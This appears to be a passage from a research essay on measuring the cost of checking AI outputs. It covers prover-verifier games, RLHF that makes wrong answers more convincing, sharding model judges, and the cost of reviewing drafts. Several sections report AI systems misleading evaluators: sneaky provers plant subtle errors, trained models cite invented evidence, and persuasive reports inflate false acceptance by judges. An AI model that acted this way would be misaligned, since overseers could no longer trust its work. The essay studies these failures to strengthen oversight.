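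Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward with a fixed penalty for any solution of the wrong kind for its role. This reward worked less well, perhaps because the helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

Ideally, the verifier never falsely rejects the helpful prover's solutions and never falsely accepts a sneaky one. A theorem in the paper connects this ideal to an equilibrium of the game, but it assumes that provers can be any deterministic function, an assumption that language models don't meet. Only experiments can show how close the training comes to this ideal and whether people benefit as well.

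### People with 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with up to 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The design followed most of the advice in the previous section. It used up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each version of the prover, assigned them at random, and relied on the prover's own errors.

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get the right final answer. Its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached correct answers. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the original model. The paper shows the accuracies only in a plot, but according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people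 made nearly twice as many errors.

With checkability training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately from round to round and needed less time. By the last round, they judged these solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and a substantially larger share of the solutions were correct.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker, although the flaws in its solutions did become subtler. One solution from a late round correctly adds the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, but then divides by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters buy four gallons of paint instead of three. People's accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this result comes from a pilot in which ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected it.

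The main test also has weaknesses. People were told to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the grader that defined correctness checked only the final answer. Anyone who rejected a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer would have been marked wrong, and the baseline's messy solutions may have included more of this kind. The test also left out problems that a prover always solved or always failed, which were about a third of the problems in each round. A stronger prover fails mainly on harder problems, so people may have judged its solutions on a harder set. Accuracy for the baseline did fall most on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

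The baseline is still a useful example of incidental complexity. Its reward depended on the final answer and not on how hard the solution was to check, so the prover gained nothing from confusing anyone. Anyone who had seen only the finished solutions might well have suspected the prover of trying to hide something.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax, a term from co-author Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's summary, training for checkability produced half as much improvement as training for correctness alone.

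That half is an estimate for one method on one set of easy problems. The prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to be clear also constrained how it reasoned. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a second model could rewrite the finished reasoning for readers, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea with a separately trained translator. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have stopped the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

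The size of the verifier also affected the results. Training went similarly with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, the method needs a verifier that is much weaker than the prover but can still follow its solutions.

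### Errors that survive three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues studied training on human feedback, or an imitation of it, instead of a game designed for legibility. One task was QuALITY, a reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The other was APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, unlike those in the OpenAI study, who were paid for completing the work.

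Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made their wrong answers more convincing:

| Task and training reward | False acceptance | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model made for the task | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| APPS, two simplest unit tests | up 18.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The abstract by Wen and colleagues reports that false acceptance rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The QuALITY rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so the 24.1 is in percentage points, and the relative increase is 59%. The APPS figure is presumably in points too, because the abstract reports both in the same sentence. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

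An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The speed-accuracy function in the previous section starts at chance and can only rise, so it can't describe evaluators who do worse than chance because a persuasive argument misled them. Experiments with such answers should allow the curve to fall below chance, whether or not it later recovers.

Evaluators reported that the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle errors about causes. On the programming task, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

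Training can favour an invented quotation if it earns a high reward, so none of this requires a plan to deceive. The experiment compared outputs and human judgements, which could look the same with or without a plan.

Wen and colleagues also tested their own trained models with a detector that had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance. This doesn't rule out a plan to deceive, because a detector for one kind of deception can miss another, but the study offers no positive evidence of one. Such evidence would have to come from other experiments, such as ones that change what the model gains from being hard to check.

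### Whether the result holds for ordinary training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll criticize how Wen and colleagues trained the models. In the QuALITY experiment, the code cut each story off so early that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward plausible arguments but could not check whether they were true. Under those conditions, the model being trained could learn little except how to persuade.

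When the critics reran the version with the general reward model, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, gave both models enough of the story and made some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50 percent. Restoring the missing text seems to account for most of the gain, because Llama 3.1 with the old truncation learned little beyond guessing. But even with that truncation, the critics no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell, so the original pattern also depended on the model or on one of the other changes.

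The first author replied that the reward model's limited information reflected earlier human experiments, where judges did not see the whole story either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The critics suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs. If so, the less readable programs that Wen and colleagues found were written that way partly to fit the limit.

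People accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models in the three- and ten-minute checks. The critics did not repeat this human study, and their findings don't invalidate it. But the bugs cast doubt on whether ordinary training on human feedback would produce such models. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when training rewards persuasion and gives the model little chance to be right.

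### What a single deadline leaves unknown

Each of these tests used a single time limit. The results at 45 seconds, three minutes and ten minutes can't be combined into one curve of accuracy over time, because the tests used different tasks and evaluators.

Suppose people judge two sets of solutions with 70 percent accuracy after 45 seconds. The first set is long but clear. People need 30 seconds to get into a solution, then improve quickly towards a *d*′ of 3. The second set is garbled. People start to improve after 15 seconds, but their *d*′ levels off at 1.2. If both follow the speed-accuracy function, accuracy at three minutes is about 93 percent for the first set and 73 percent for the second. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline solutions were both longer and less intelligible than the originals, so either difference could account for part of the drop.

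The QuALITY deadline raises the same doubt. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,750 words, which takes an adult 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, most evaluators could only have searched the passage for the evidence the model cited. With 20 minutes, they might have caught the invented quotations, or they might still have believed the argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave evaluators 20 minutes per question to search online, but it used different questions and again tested only one time limit.

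Few human studies since 2024 have compared different checking times. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether content, some of it AI-generated, was true. Judgements that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were right 74.1 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for faster ones. But people chose their own pace, so the difference may reflect which items they spent longer on or which people were careful. The paper describes the result as exploratory.

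An experiment with pathologists and other medical experts came closer to the right design because it tested them both with and without time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that wrong AI advice led 28 experts into an error in 38 of 560 cases, about 7 percent, and that the rate was about the same in both conditions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), apparently a later account of the same experiment, argues that the errors became more severe under time pressure. The statistical support for that is thin, because in the 2024 analysis neither time pressure nor its interaction with AI advice had a significant effect on how far the experts' estimates were from the truth. Two conditions are also too few to show where a curve rises or levels off.

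Nobody appears to have repeated either 2024 human experiment with newer models. Two later papers come closest, but neither timed people checking answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of evasive or unsupported statements, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' argument. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer opening parts of 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 newer models and measured how accurate the weaker models became. The leading open models did relatively poorly on the paper's measures. Because the readers were models, the results provide little evidence about how long a person would need to find an error.

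### Several ways to spend computation

Experiments with model evaluators are cheaper and can vary computation over a wide range. *SLMJury* (2026) gives judges budgets from 10 to 8,192 tokens. Some models always reason before they answer, which takes more than 10 tokens, so they give no verdict at the smallest budget.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) distinguishes between using a larger budget to run several independent checks and average them, and using it to extend a single check so that the model can correct itself. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains from repeating an evaluation and also from splitting it into separate criteria. Because evaluators can use the same number of tokens in such different ways, token count alone may not predict their accuracy.

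Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested this directly. Their judges check long documents against many requirements. "Sharding" means dividing the requirements into groups and giving each group to a separate run of the same model, which still sees the whole document. With 120 requirements and a basic budget *B* per run, the arrangements would look like this:

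| Arrangement | Requirements per run | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 120 | *B* |
| One judge with the full budget | 120 | 10*B* |
| Ten judges who each check everything | 120 | 10*B* |
| Ten judges with separate groups (sharding) | 12 | 10*B* |

Comparing the second row with the fourth shows the effect of fewer decisions per run, since both rows have the same total budget and the same budget per requirement.

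The largest effect came from PaperBench, where experts had graded attempts to replicate AI research papers. Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On a submission with 116 requirements, a single Claude Opus 4.8 judge reached 0.604. Giving it the full computation budget did not improve agreement (0.598), while the sharded judges reached 0.789.

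When there were few requirements, it helped to have the single judge fill in a table with a quotation and a verdict for each one. But sharding's advantage over the table grew from 0.019 at 16 requirements to 0.173 at 116.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On legal documents that lawyers had graded, Opus 4.8 reached 0.612 alone, 0.628 with the full budget and 0.655 with sharding, and the interval around the last difference barely excluded zero. On 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, sharding raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.340 to 0.416, while the full budget left it at 0.340. Stronger judges gained nothing from sharding there, apparently because they could already handle 22 questions. Sharding also did not help when a judge could check each item just by reading it.

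Extra computation sometimes helped a single judge. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.68 to 0.75 with the full budget, matching a sharded panel of the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a synthetic arithmetic task, the larger budget eliminated the problem.

The budgets in these comparisons count tool calls or a token allowance. They exclude the work of rereading the document in every run, which is large if each run handles a single requirement. In one test, checking requirements in groups of 32 gave a higher kappa than checking them one at a time (0.86 against 0.73) and used about a twenty-third as many input tokens.

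### When the producer chooses the presentation

Akinwande and colleagues also asked what a producer could gain from an overloaded judge. When overloaded judges had to report which requirements they had checked, they reported leaving 73 to 84 percent unchecked. Without encouragement from the producer, the judges mostly rejected what they had not checked, so their errors were false rejections.

An attacker wrote eight reports, each arguing that the same unchanged work met every requirement, and submitted the one that the judge accepted most readily. On one PaperBench submission, this raised the judge's false acceptance of unmet requirements from 8.0 to 30.3 percent. With sharding, the rate under the same attack was 4.2 percent.

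In a test on computer code, a single honest description helped the judge tell good changes from faulty ones. The best of eight persuasive descriptions made the judge worse at this than it was with no description.

Sharding gave less protection when the attacker argued persuasively on each requirement separately. On the legal documents, a memo that did this raised false acceptance from 33 to 51 percent, and sharding lowered it only to 40 percent. The judge had examined each requirement but had heard only one side. Adding a second model that argued the opposite case reduced false acceptance to 16 percent.

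### Why budget is more than one number

To explain the results, Akinwande and colleagues separate the budget from the number of decisions. Suppose a judge has budget *b* for *n* requirements. The probability that it detects a particular failure is

ρ · *g*(*b*/*n*) · *h*(*n*)

Here ρ is the probability that the evidence could expose the failure. The function *g* rises or stays level as the budget per requirement grows. The function *h* stays near 1 while the number of requirements is within the judge's capacity, and falls beyond that. A formula of this kind explained 91 percent of the variation in agreement on a synthetic task built to test the idea, but nobody has shown that it fits real documents equally well.

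One judge who checks 30 requirements in 60 minutes has two minutes for each, and so does each of six judges who checks five requirements in ten minutes. In the formula, *g* is the same for both arrangements, but *h*(30) may be much lower than *h*(5). Researchers who report an accuracy-time curve should therefore give the number of decisions the evaluator makes in one sitting, as well as the time or computation allowed. For models, they should also say whether that allowance is for one long check or several separate ones.

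This matters most when a curve levels off below the target, which the previous section took as a sign that no amount of time would be enough for the evaluator. The single Opus 4.8 judge seemed to fit that description on 116 requirements, since its agreement with the experts stayed near 0.60 even with a much larger budget. The same model did far better with fewer requirements per run, so the limit depended on how the work was divided as well as on the model. All the judges in the sharding experiments were models, so it is still unknown whether people behave the same way.

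Evaluators may also leave part of their budget unused. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had AI reviewers check briefs, 30 percent of which contained planted errors. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When it gave the rate as 3 percent, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Across all conditions, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. They could find these errors, and a larger budget would not have helped in the reviews where they looked nothing up.

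## Comparing the cost of checking with the cost of producing

The same answer can cost less to check than to produce under one method of comparison and more under another. Someone comparing the two costs can subtract one from the other or divide one by the other. They can count human minutes, money or computation, for one agent or for two, with or without failed attempts.

### Choosing the comparison

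Suppose a junior analyst spends 40 minutes using a language model to draft a tax memo. The analyst costs $30 an hour and the computation costs $4. A specialist who costs $240 an hour then checks the memo in 15 minutes.

| | Producing | Checking | Checking minus producing | Checking divided by producing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | −25 minutes | 0.375 |
| Money | $24 | $60 | +$36 | 2.5 |
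| Computation | $4 | $0 | −$4 | 0 |

Checking takes less human time than producing but costs more, because a minute of the specialist's time costs eight times as much as a minute of the analyst's.

The ratio of checking cost to production cost doesn't show scale. It is 0.1 for a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve and one second to check, and also for a proof that takes ten years to find and one year to check. The difference between the two costs shows how much time or money is involved, but a difference of 25 minutes matters much more for a memo than for a proof. If a study reports both costs, readers can calculate either measure.

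When the producer and the evaluator are different agents, the comparison also reflects each one's speed and skill. If a model writes a page in 30 seconds and a person takes five minutes to check it, checking may still be the easier task for either of them. Comparing the effort of producing and checking for a single agent is more informative about the task, but employers often want to know about a particular working arrangement, which a comparison between two agents measures better.

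The ratio also depends on who rejects the failed drafts. Suppose only one draft in four is good enough. If the specialist has to reject the other three, each accepted memo takes 160 minutes to produce and 60 to check, so the ratio in human time is still 0.375. If the analyst discards the bad drafts, the specialist spends only 15 minutes and the ratio falls to 0.09. But the analyst has to check the drafts to find the bad ones, and the lower ratio counts that checking as production.

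### Gaps in success rates

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for two quantities. One is the difference between how often a model judges answers correctly and how often it produces correct ones. The other is the difference in how much computation judging and producing take. A model can be much more reliable at judging answers than at producing them even when both take the same amount of computation, so the first gap doesn't imply the second.

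*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates on recent problems from mathematics competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and human experts marked all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The experts counted a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake. They marked 58 percent of the steps correct.

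Each model also judged its own solutions. The solve rate is the share of a solution's steps that the experts marked correct, and the verification rate is the share on which the model agreed with the experts. For all three models, the verification rate was higher than the solve rate on all but a few problems.

A model can't get this result by accepting everything. If six of ten steps are correct and the model accepts all ten, it agrees with the experts on six, so both rates are 60 percent. If it rejects three of the four incorrect steps and one of the correct ones, it agrees on eight, and its verification rate is 80 percent. But a model that rejected everything would also show a gap on any solution with more incorrect steps than correct ones, so interpreting the gap requires the two error rates as well.

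The scores that Pandit and colleagues report for all 1,860 steps imply that GPT-5 accepted about 94 percent of the correct steps and caught about 79 percent of the incorrect ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps but caught only 44 percent of the incorrect ones. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weakest of the 29 models tested as verifiers, caught about 10 percent. The weaker models failed mainly by accepting incorrect steps.

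The models' success as verifiers also depended on how much computation they used. gpt-oss-120B's score on a measure that combines the two rates rose from 61 to 75 when the model reasoned for longer. Taking a majority vote over several short checks made almost no difference for the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

In the same project, however, checking a solution appears to have taken experts longer than writing one took a model. The experts spent more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most 15 minutes to write one. Those hours include three rounds of review, so a single check to a lower standard would have taken less time. The finding that verifying is "easier" refers to the models' reliability, not to how much work checking takes a person.

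In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) looked for a similar gap on questions answered by a single fact. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then asked the models either to name the cure or to say whether a proposed cure was right.

The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When new training replaced an old answer with a different one, the models produced the new answer but often accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither produce nor verify facts with little coverage, could only verify those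 with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for well-covered facts.

Comparing the two accuracies directly would exaggerate the gap, because guessing can get half of the yes-or-no questions right but will almost never produce the name of a cure. Davidson and colleagues therefore define a verification score as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the more likely verdict. When half of the proposed answers are wrong, that baseline is 0.5, so a perfect verifier scores 0.5 while a perfect producer scores 1. Subtracting one score from the other therefore still makes little sense. The order in which the two abilities appear is better evidence.

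Naming a cure and judging a proposed cure each take one question to the same model, so there is little reason to expect their costs to differ much.

### Gaps in cost

In *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors*, Rivin (2026) built problems whose answers take very little computation to check for anyone who knows how he made them. Each problem lists some three-by-three matrices of whole numbers and asks about the set of all matrices that can be made by multiplying them and their inverses together. Rivin starts from secret data from which a short formula gives the answer. He then scrambles the matrices by multiplying them by one another until some entries have about 40 digits.

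A program with the secret data needs at most about a millisecond to check an answer. On two problems, Gemini took about 30 seconds each and GPT Pro took 14 and 16 minutes, and all four answers were correct. The models took between 30,000 and almost a million times as long as the program. On another problem, Gemini stopped with an error, and GPT Pro ran for 152 minutes before responding that it didn't know. Rivin estimates that this attempt cost about $5, against less than a cent for the check. These are single attempts by two models, so they illustrate the gap but don't give a reliable average.

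An evaluator can check an answer in a millisecond only with the secret data. The correct answer to the problem that neither model solved is a 23-digit number, and someone with only the matrices might have to solve the whole problem to check it. That would include deciding whether particular matrices belong to the set, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can always do this. By contrast, anyone can check that 8,051 is composite by multiplying its factors, 83 and 97.

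An answer key can also be wrong. For a simpler problem that Rivin included as a control, the key originally gave 6. GPT Pro answered 12, which led him to find the mistake. Until he fixed it, a check against the key would have rejected a correct answer just as quickly.

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes a result that took about two weeks to produce and more than a month to verify. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that repeatedly gives more weight to the training examples it gets wrong. In 2012, three researchers asked whether a common version of it always settles into a repeating cycle of weights. Wang found a counterexample using GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

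GPT-5.4 Pro spent about 64 hours responding to prompts:

| Activity | Model time |
|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 18.9 hours |
| Construction and refinement | 32.7 hours |
| Verification | 12.5 hours |

Leaving out the exploration and failed attempts would reduce the model's production time from 51.6 hours to 32.7. Wang estimates that all 64 hours would have cost about $1,250 at the prices OpenAI charges developers. This estimate excludes the use of Claude and the human work, and most of the checking was human work.

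The human review took so long mainly because the models' presentation had gaps and ambiguities and the argument was long and intricate. A program confirms the proof's finite calculations in exact arithmetic, including the first 140 steps of the algorithm. People still had to check the reasoning that leads from those calculations to the theorem.

The two weeks and the month are elapsed times, not hours of work, and they come from one project. Checking took longer than production by a person and two models, but Wang thinks it was far less work than finding the proof without AI would have been. For people alone, then, checking was probably less work than producing.

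The two cases differ mainly in what the evaluator had at the start. Rivin's program could compute the answer and only had to compare it with the model's. Wang had no known answer and had to judge a long argument, only part of which a program could check. If Rivin's models had needed to prove their answers to readers who lacked the secret data, checking them might also have taken hours.

### The limit that review time puts on speed

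*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. Some tasks become cheap to automate but remain too expensive to verify. Firms then have a reason to use the output unchecked, because they keep the gains while others bear part of the harm. Catalini and colleagues also warn against using AI to check the output, since it may share the producer's blind spots. They conclude that the gap between what firms can afford to automate and what they can afford to verify will widen. This assumes that verification costs fall more slowly than automation costs, though certificates or clearer explanations could make verification cheaper in some fields. The paper is theoretical and does not measure these costs.

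*Counting the Bandages* calculates a limit on the speed-up from AI when a person has to specify a task, wait for a draft and check it. Even if every draft is perfect, the task takes at least the sum of those three times, so the speed-up is at most the time the task takes without AI divided by that sum.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, reports that an expert needs 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to write a draft and reviewing it takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the expert if nobody reviews the draft, but with review the speedup is at most 404/(4.5 + 109), or about 3.6 times.

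The estimated speed-up is lower because many drafts fail. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's in 39 percent of comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues treat the rest as failures. If the expert tries one draft and redoes the task when it fails, the average time is 4.5 minutes for the draft, 109 for review, and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If the expert keeps requesting drafts until one succeeds, each success takes 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, of which about 279 are review, and the speed-up is 1.39. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 percent of the time, repeated attempts took more than twice as long as working without AI.

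The limit of 3.6 changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| As calculated in *Counting the Bandages* | 3.6 |
| Review takes half as long | 6.8 |
| The expert's own work needs the same review | 4.5 |
| Specifying the task takes 30 minutes | 2.8 |
| The task takes 569 minutes without AI | 5.0 |

The review time is the time graders spent ranking two or more pieces of work and justifying their choices, so reviewing one draft might well be faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the review of human work, although they say it is common. The 569 minutes is the 9.49-hour mean they list for the benchmark's 220 public tasks. Since they combined separately collected times and didn't time experts working with GPT-5, 3.6 is best read as a rough limit for a workflow in which someone reviews every draft in full.

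### How much checking is worthwhile

That calculation takes the review time as given. *Counting the Bandages* also models how long an evaluator should check. In this model, a draft contains a defect with probability *q*, and an evaluator who checks for *V* minutes misses it with probability exp(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. A defect takes *R* minutes to repair if the evaluator finds it, and uses up *c* minutes later if the evaluator misses it.

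Another minute of checking reduces the probability of letting a defect through by about *q* exp(−*V*/κ)/κ, and each defect caught saves *c* − *R* minutes. The evaluator should stop when that minute saves only one minute on average, which happens when

*q* exp(−*V*/κ) = κ/(*c* − *R*)

The left side is the probability that a draft goes out with a defect. The right side doesn't include *q*, so at the best stopping point the same share of drafts go out with a defect, however good the producer is.

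If κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, that share is 5/590, or 0.85 percent. The evaluator should check each draft for 12.3 minutes when 10 percent of drafts have a defect, and for 0.8 minutes when 1 percent do. The more accurate producer saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the finished work is no more reliable. Checking isn't worth the time when fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts have a defect.

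Misplaced trust can waste more time than it saves in this model. An evaluator who thinks that 1 percent of drafts have a defect when 10 percent do will check each draft for 0.8 minutes and let 8.5 percent of drafts through with a defect. This saves about 12 minutes of work per draft, but once the later damage is included, the total is 33.5 minutes higher than if the evaluator had checked for the right length of time.

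The model assumes that an evaluator who keeps looking will eventually find any defect. Under the speed-accuracy function described earlier, the evaluator may never find some defects, because discrimination can level off below the target. Suppose the evaluator can't recognise half of the defects, however long they look. Then at least 5 percent of drafts go out defective when *q* is 10 percent, and at least 0.5 percent when *q* is 1 percent, so a better producer does make the finished work more reliable. Hard2Verify's weaker verifiers missed so many errors that it seems more realistic to assume they would never find some defects. The model also leaves out false alarms, which use up time on sound drafts.

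The paper's experiment with AI reviewers supports only part of the model. Reviewers who could look up zero, one, three or nine figures caught 0, 32, 48 and 100 percent of the planted errors. The fitted exponential curve predicts about 62 percent for three lookups rather than 48, but the difference could be chance, since there were only 25 drafts at each limit. When reviewers chose their own effort, 96 percent of reviews looked up either nothing or all nine figures, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase. Reviewers who looked up all nine figures caught every error, so the experiment couldn't test whether a constant share of defects gets through when evaluators check for the best length of time.

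In a separate test, having a cheaper model draft briefs that were then reviewed cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the same briefs alone. The final briefs had no errors with either method, but the cheaper model's drafts had none even before review.

### Why a large gap is not evidence of obfuscation

If a better model lets the analyst produce the same tax memo for $6 instead of $24, the ratio of checking cost to production cost rises from 2.5 to 10, even though the memo is no harder to check. Cheaper computation can raise this ratio for any kind of answer, whatever the producer's motives.

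Checking can also take a long time for ordinary reasons. Wang's review took a month because the problem was hard and the presentation was unclear. Later work with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions that needed checking. Some of the original complexity could therefore be removed, but nothing in Wang's account suggests that the models gained from it.

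Obfuscation can lower the ratio of checking cost to production cost, because confusing an evaluator may take work. Suppose someone spends an extra $100 complicating the $24 memo, which raises the cost of checking it from $60 to $120. The ratio falls from 2.5 to 0.97, although the memo costs twice as much to check. Someone would have to compare the checking costs of the two versions to see the increase.

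## Comparing an answer with a reference explanation

To find the excess verification cost, an experimenter times evaluators on the given explanations and on their references, the versions written to be easy to check. If *V*(α) is the verification cost of the given explanations at accuracy α, and *V*ᵣ(α) is that of their references, then

excess(α) = *V*(α) − *V*ᵣ(α)

The invented evaluator who follows the speed-accuracy function needs 6.6 minutes to reach 75 percent accuracy. In this example, that is the time for the references, and badly ordered steps in the given versions halve the rate of improvement from 0.2 to 0.1 per minute. The starting delay is still one minute, but the time after it doubles from 5.6 minutes to 11.2. The given versions therefore take 12.2 minutes, and the excess is 5.6 minutes.

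A different target gives a different excess:

| Target accuracy | Reference (minutes) | Given version (minutes) | Excess (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.7 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 6.6 | 12.2 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 10.2 | 19.4 | 9.2 |

If the given versions instead had a preamble that took 5.6 minutes to read, the excess would be 5.6 minutes at every target. If they left out something the evaluator needs, so that *d*′ levelled off at 1.2, accuracy would never reach 75 percent and the excess would have no finite value. A study should then report that the evaluator reaches the target in 6.6 minutes with the references but never reaches it with the given versions.

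Comparing accuracy at a single deadline can't replace this calculation, because the gap in accuracy depends on the deadline. After one minute, the invented evaluator is 50 percent accurate on both the references and the given versions. After 6.6 minutes, it is 75 percent accurate on the references and 67 percent on the given versions. After an hour, it is 84 percent accurate on both.

### Running the comparison

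The experimenter needs a reference for every answer, including the incorrect ones. Evaluators could learn to accept anything clear if only the correct answers had clear versions. The reference for an incorrect answer should be easy to follow and reach the same wrong conclusion by the same faulty reasoning. Repairing the error would change the answer, and cutting the faulty step would remove what the evaluator is supposed to find.

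The next step is to confirm that each reference keeps the necessary content. Before collecting any times, the experimenter lists the premises, steps, evidence and qualifications that an evaluator needs to judge the answer. For example, the 22 failed divisions of 8,051 go on the list only if the claim is about that number's smallest prime factor. Someone who did not write the reference then checks it against the list. Without this check, a rewriter could make a reference quick to read by leaving out necessary content, and the given version would look padded for including it.

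The experimenter then assigns versions to evaluators at random. An evaluator can judge the given versions of some answers and the references for others, but should not judge both versions of the same answer. Both versions should go to the same number of evaluators at each time budget, and should appear in the same layout without labels identifying them.

Finally, the experimenter fits one accuracy-time curve to the given versions and another to the references, finds the time at which each reaches the target accuracy, and subtracts the reference time from the given version's time. The difference is less certain than either time. If each time has a standard error of 2 minutes and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 minutes, so an excess of 5.6 minutes would be barely distinguishable from chance. Reporting false acceptance and false rejection for both versions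 also helps, because a well-written reference may make evaluators more trusting, which would reduce false rejections but could increase false acceptances.

### Where references come from

A subject expert is the natural choice to write a reference because an expert can tell which steps the argument depends on. But experts are expensive and tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. If the evaluators are novices, a few novices should try the reference before the experiment begins.

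Another approach is to collect several explanations that pass the content check and keep the shortest or, better, the one evaluators check fastest. Choosing the fastest biases its measured time downward. If ten explanations all take about seven minutes to check and each measurement is off by a minute or two, the fastest will probably appear to take five. A new group of evaluators should therefore time the chosen explanation again.

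A language model can produce many more references by rewriting existing solutions. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, from February 2026, trains a model to do this in order to avoid the legibility tax of the original prover-verifier game. In the decoupled game, a solver first learns only to get answers right, and its solutions then stay fixed. A translator rewrites each solution for a smaller verifier.

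The translator has two roles, much like the prover in the original game. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer and explain every step. In the sneaky role, it also receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A theorem shows that at the game's equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every incorrect solution that anyone could write, but real models only approximate this behavior.

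On 1,024 test problems in grade-school mathematics, the solver was 57.0 percent accurate and the translator 56.9 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so there was almost no legibility tax. A version of the original game trained for comparison was 22.3 percent accurate. This gap probably exaggerates the advantage of the decoupled game, because the comparison used different models and training settings from the original study. The paper also mentions that its single-model prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

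Nobody has timed people checking these translations, and the paper reports no human experiments. Its evidence that the text became easier to check is that the outputs generally grew shorter and more structured over eight rounds of training.

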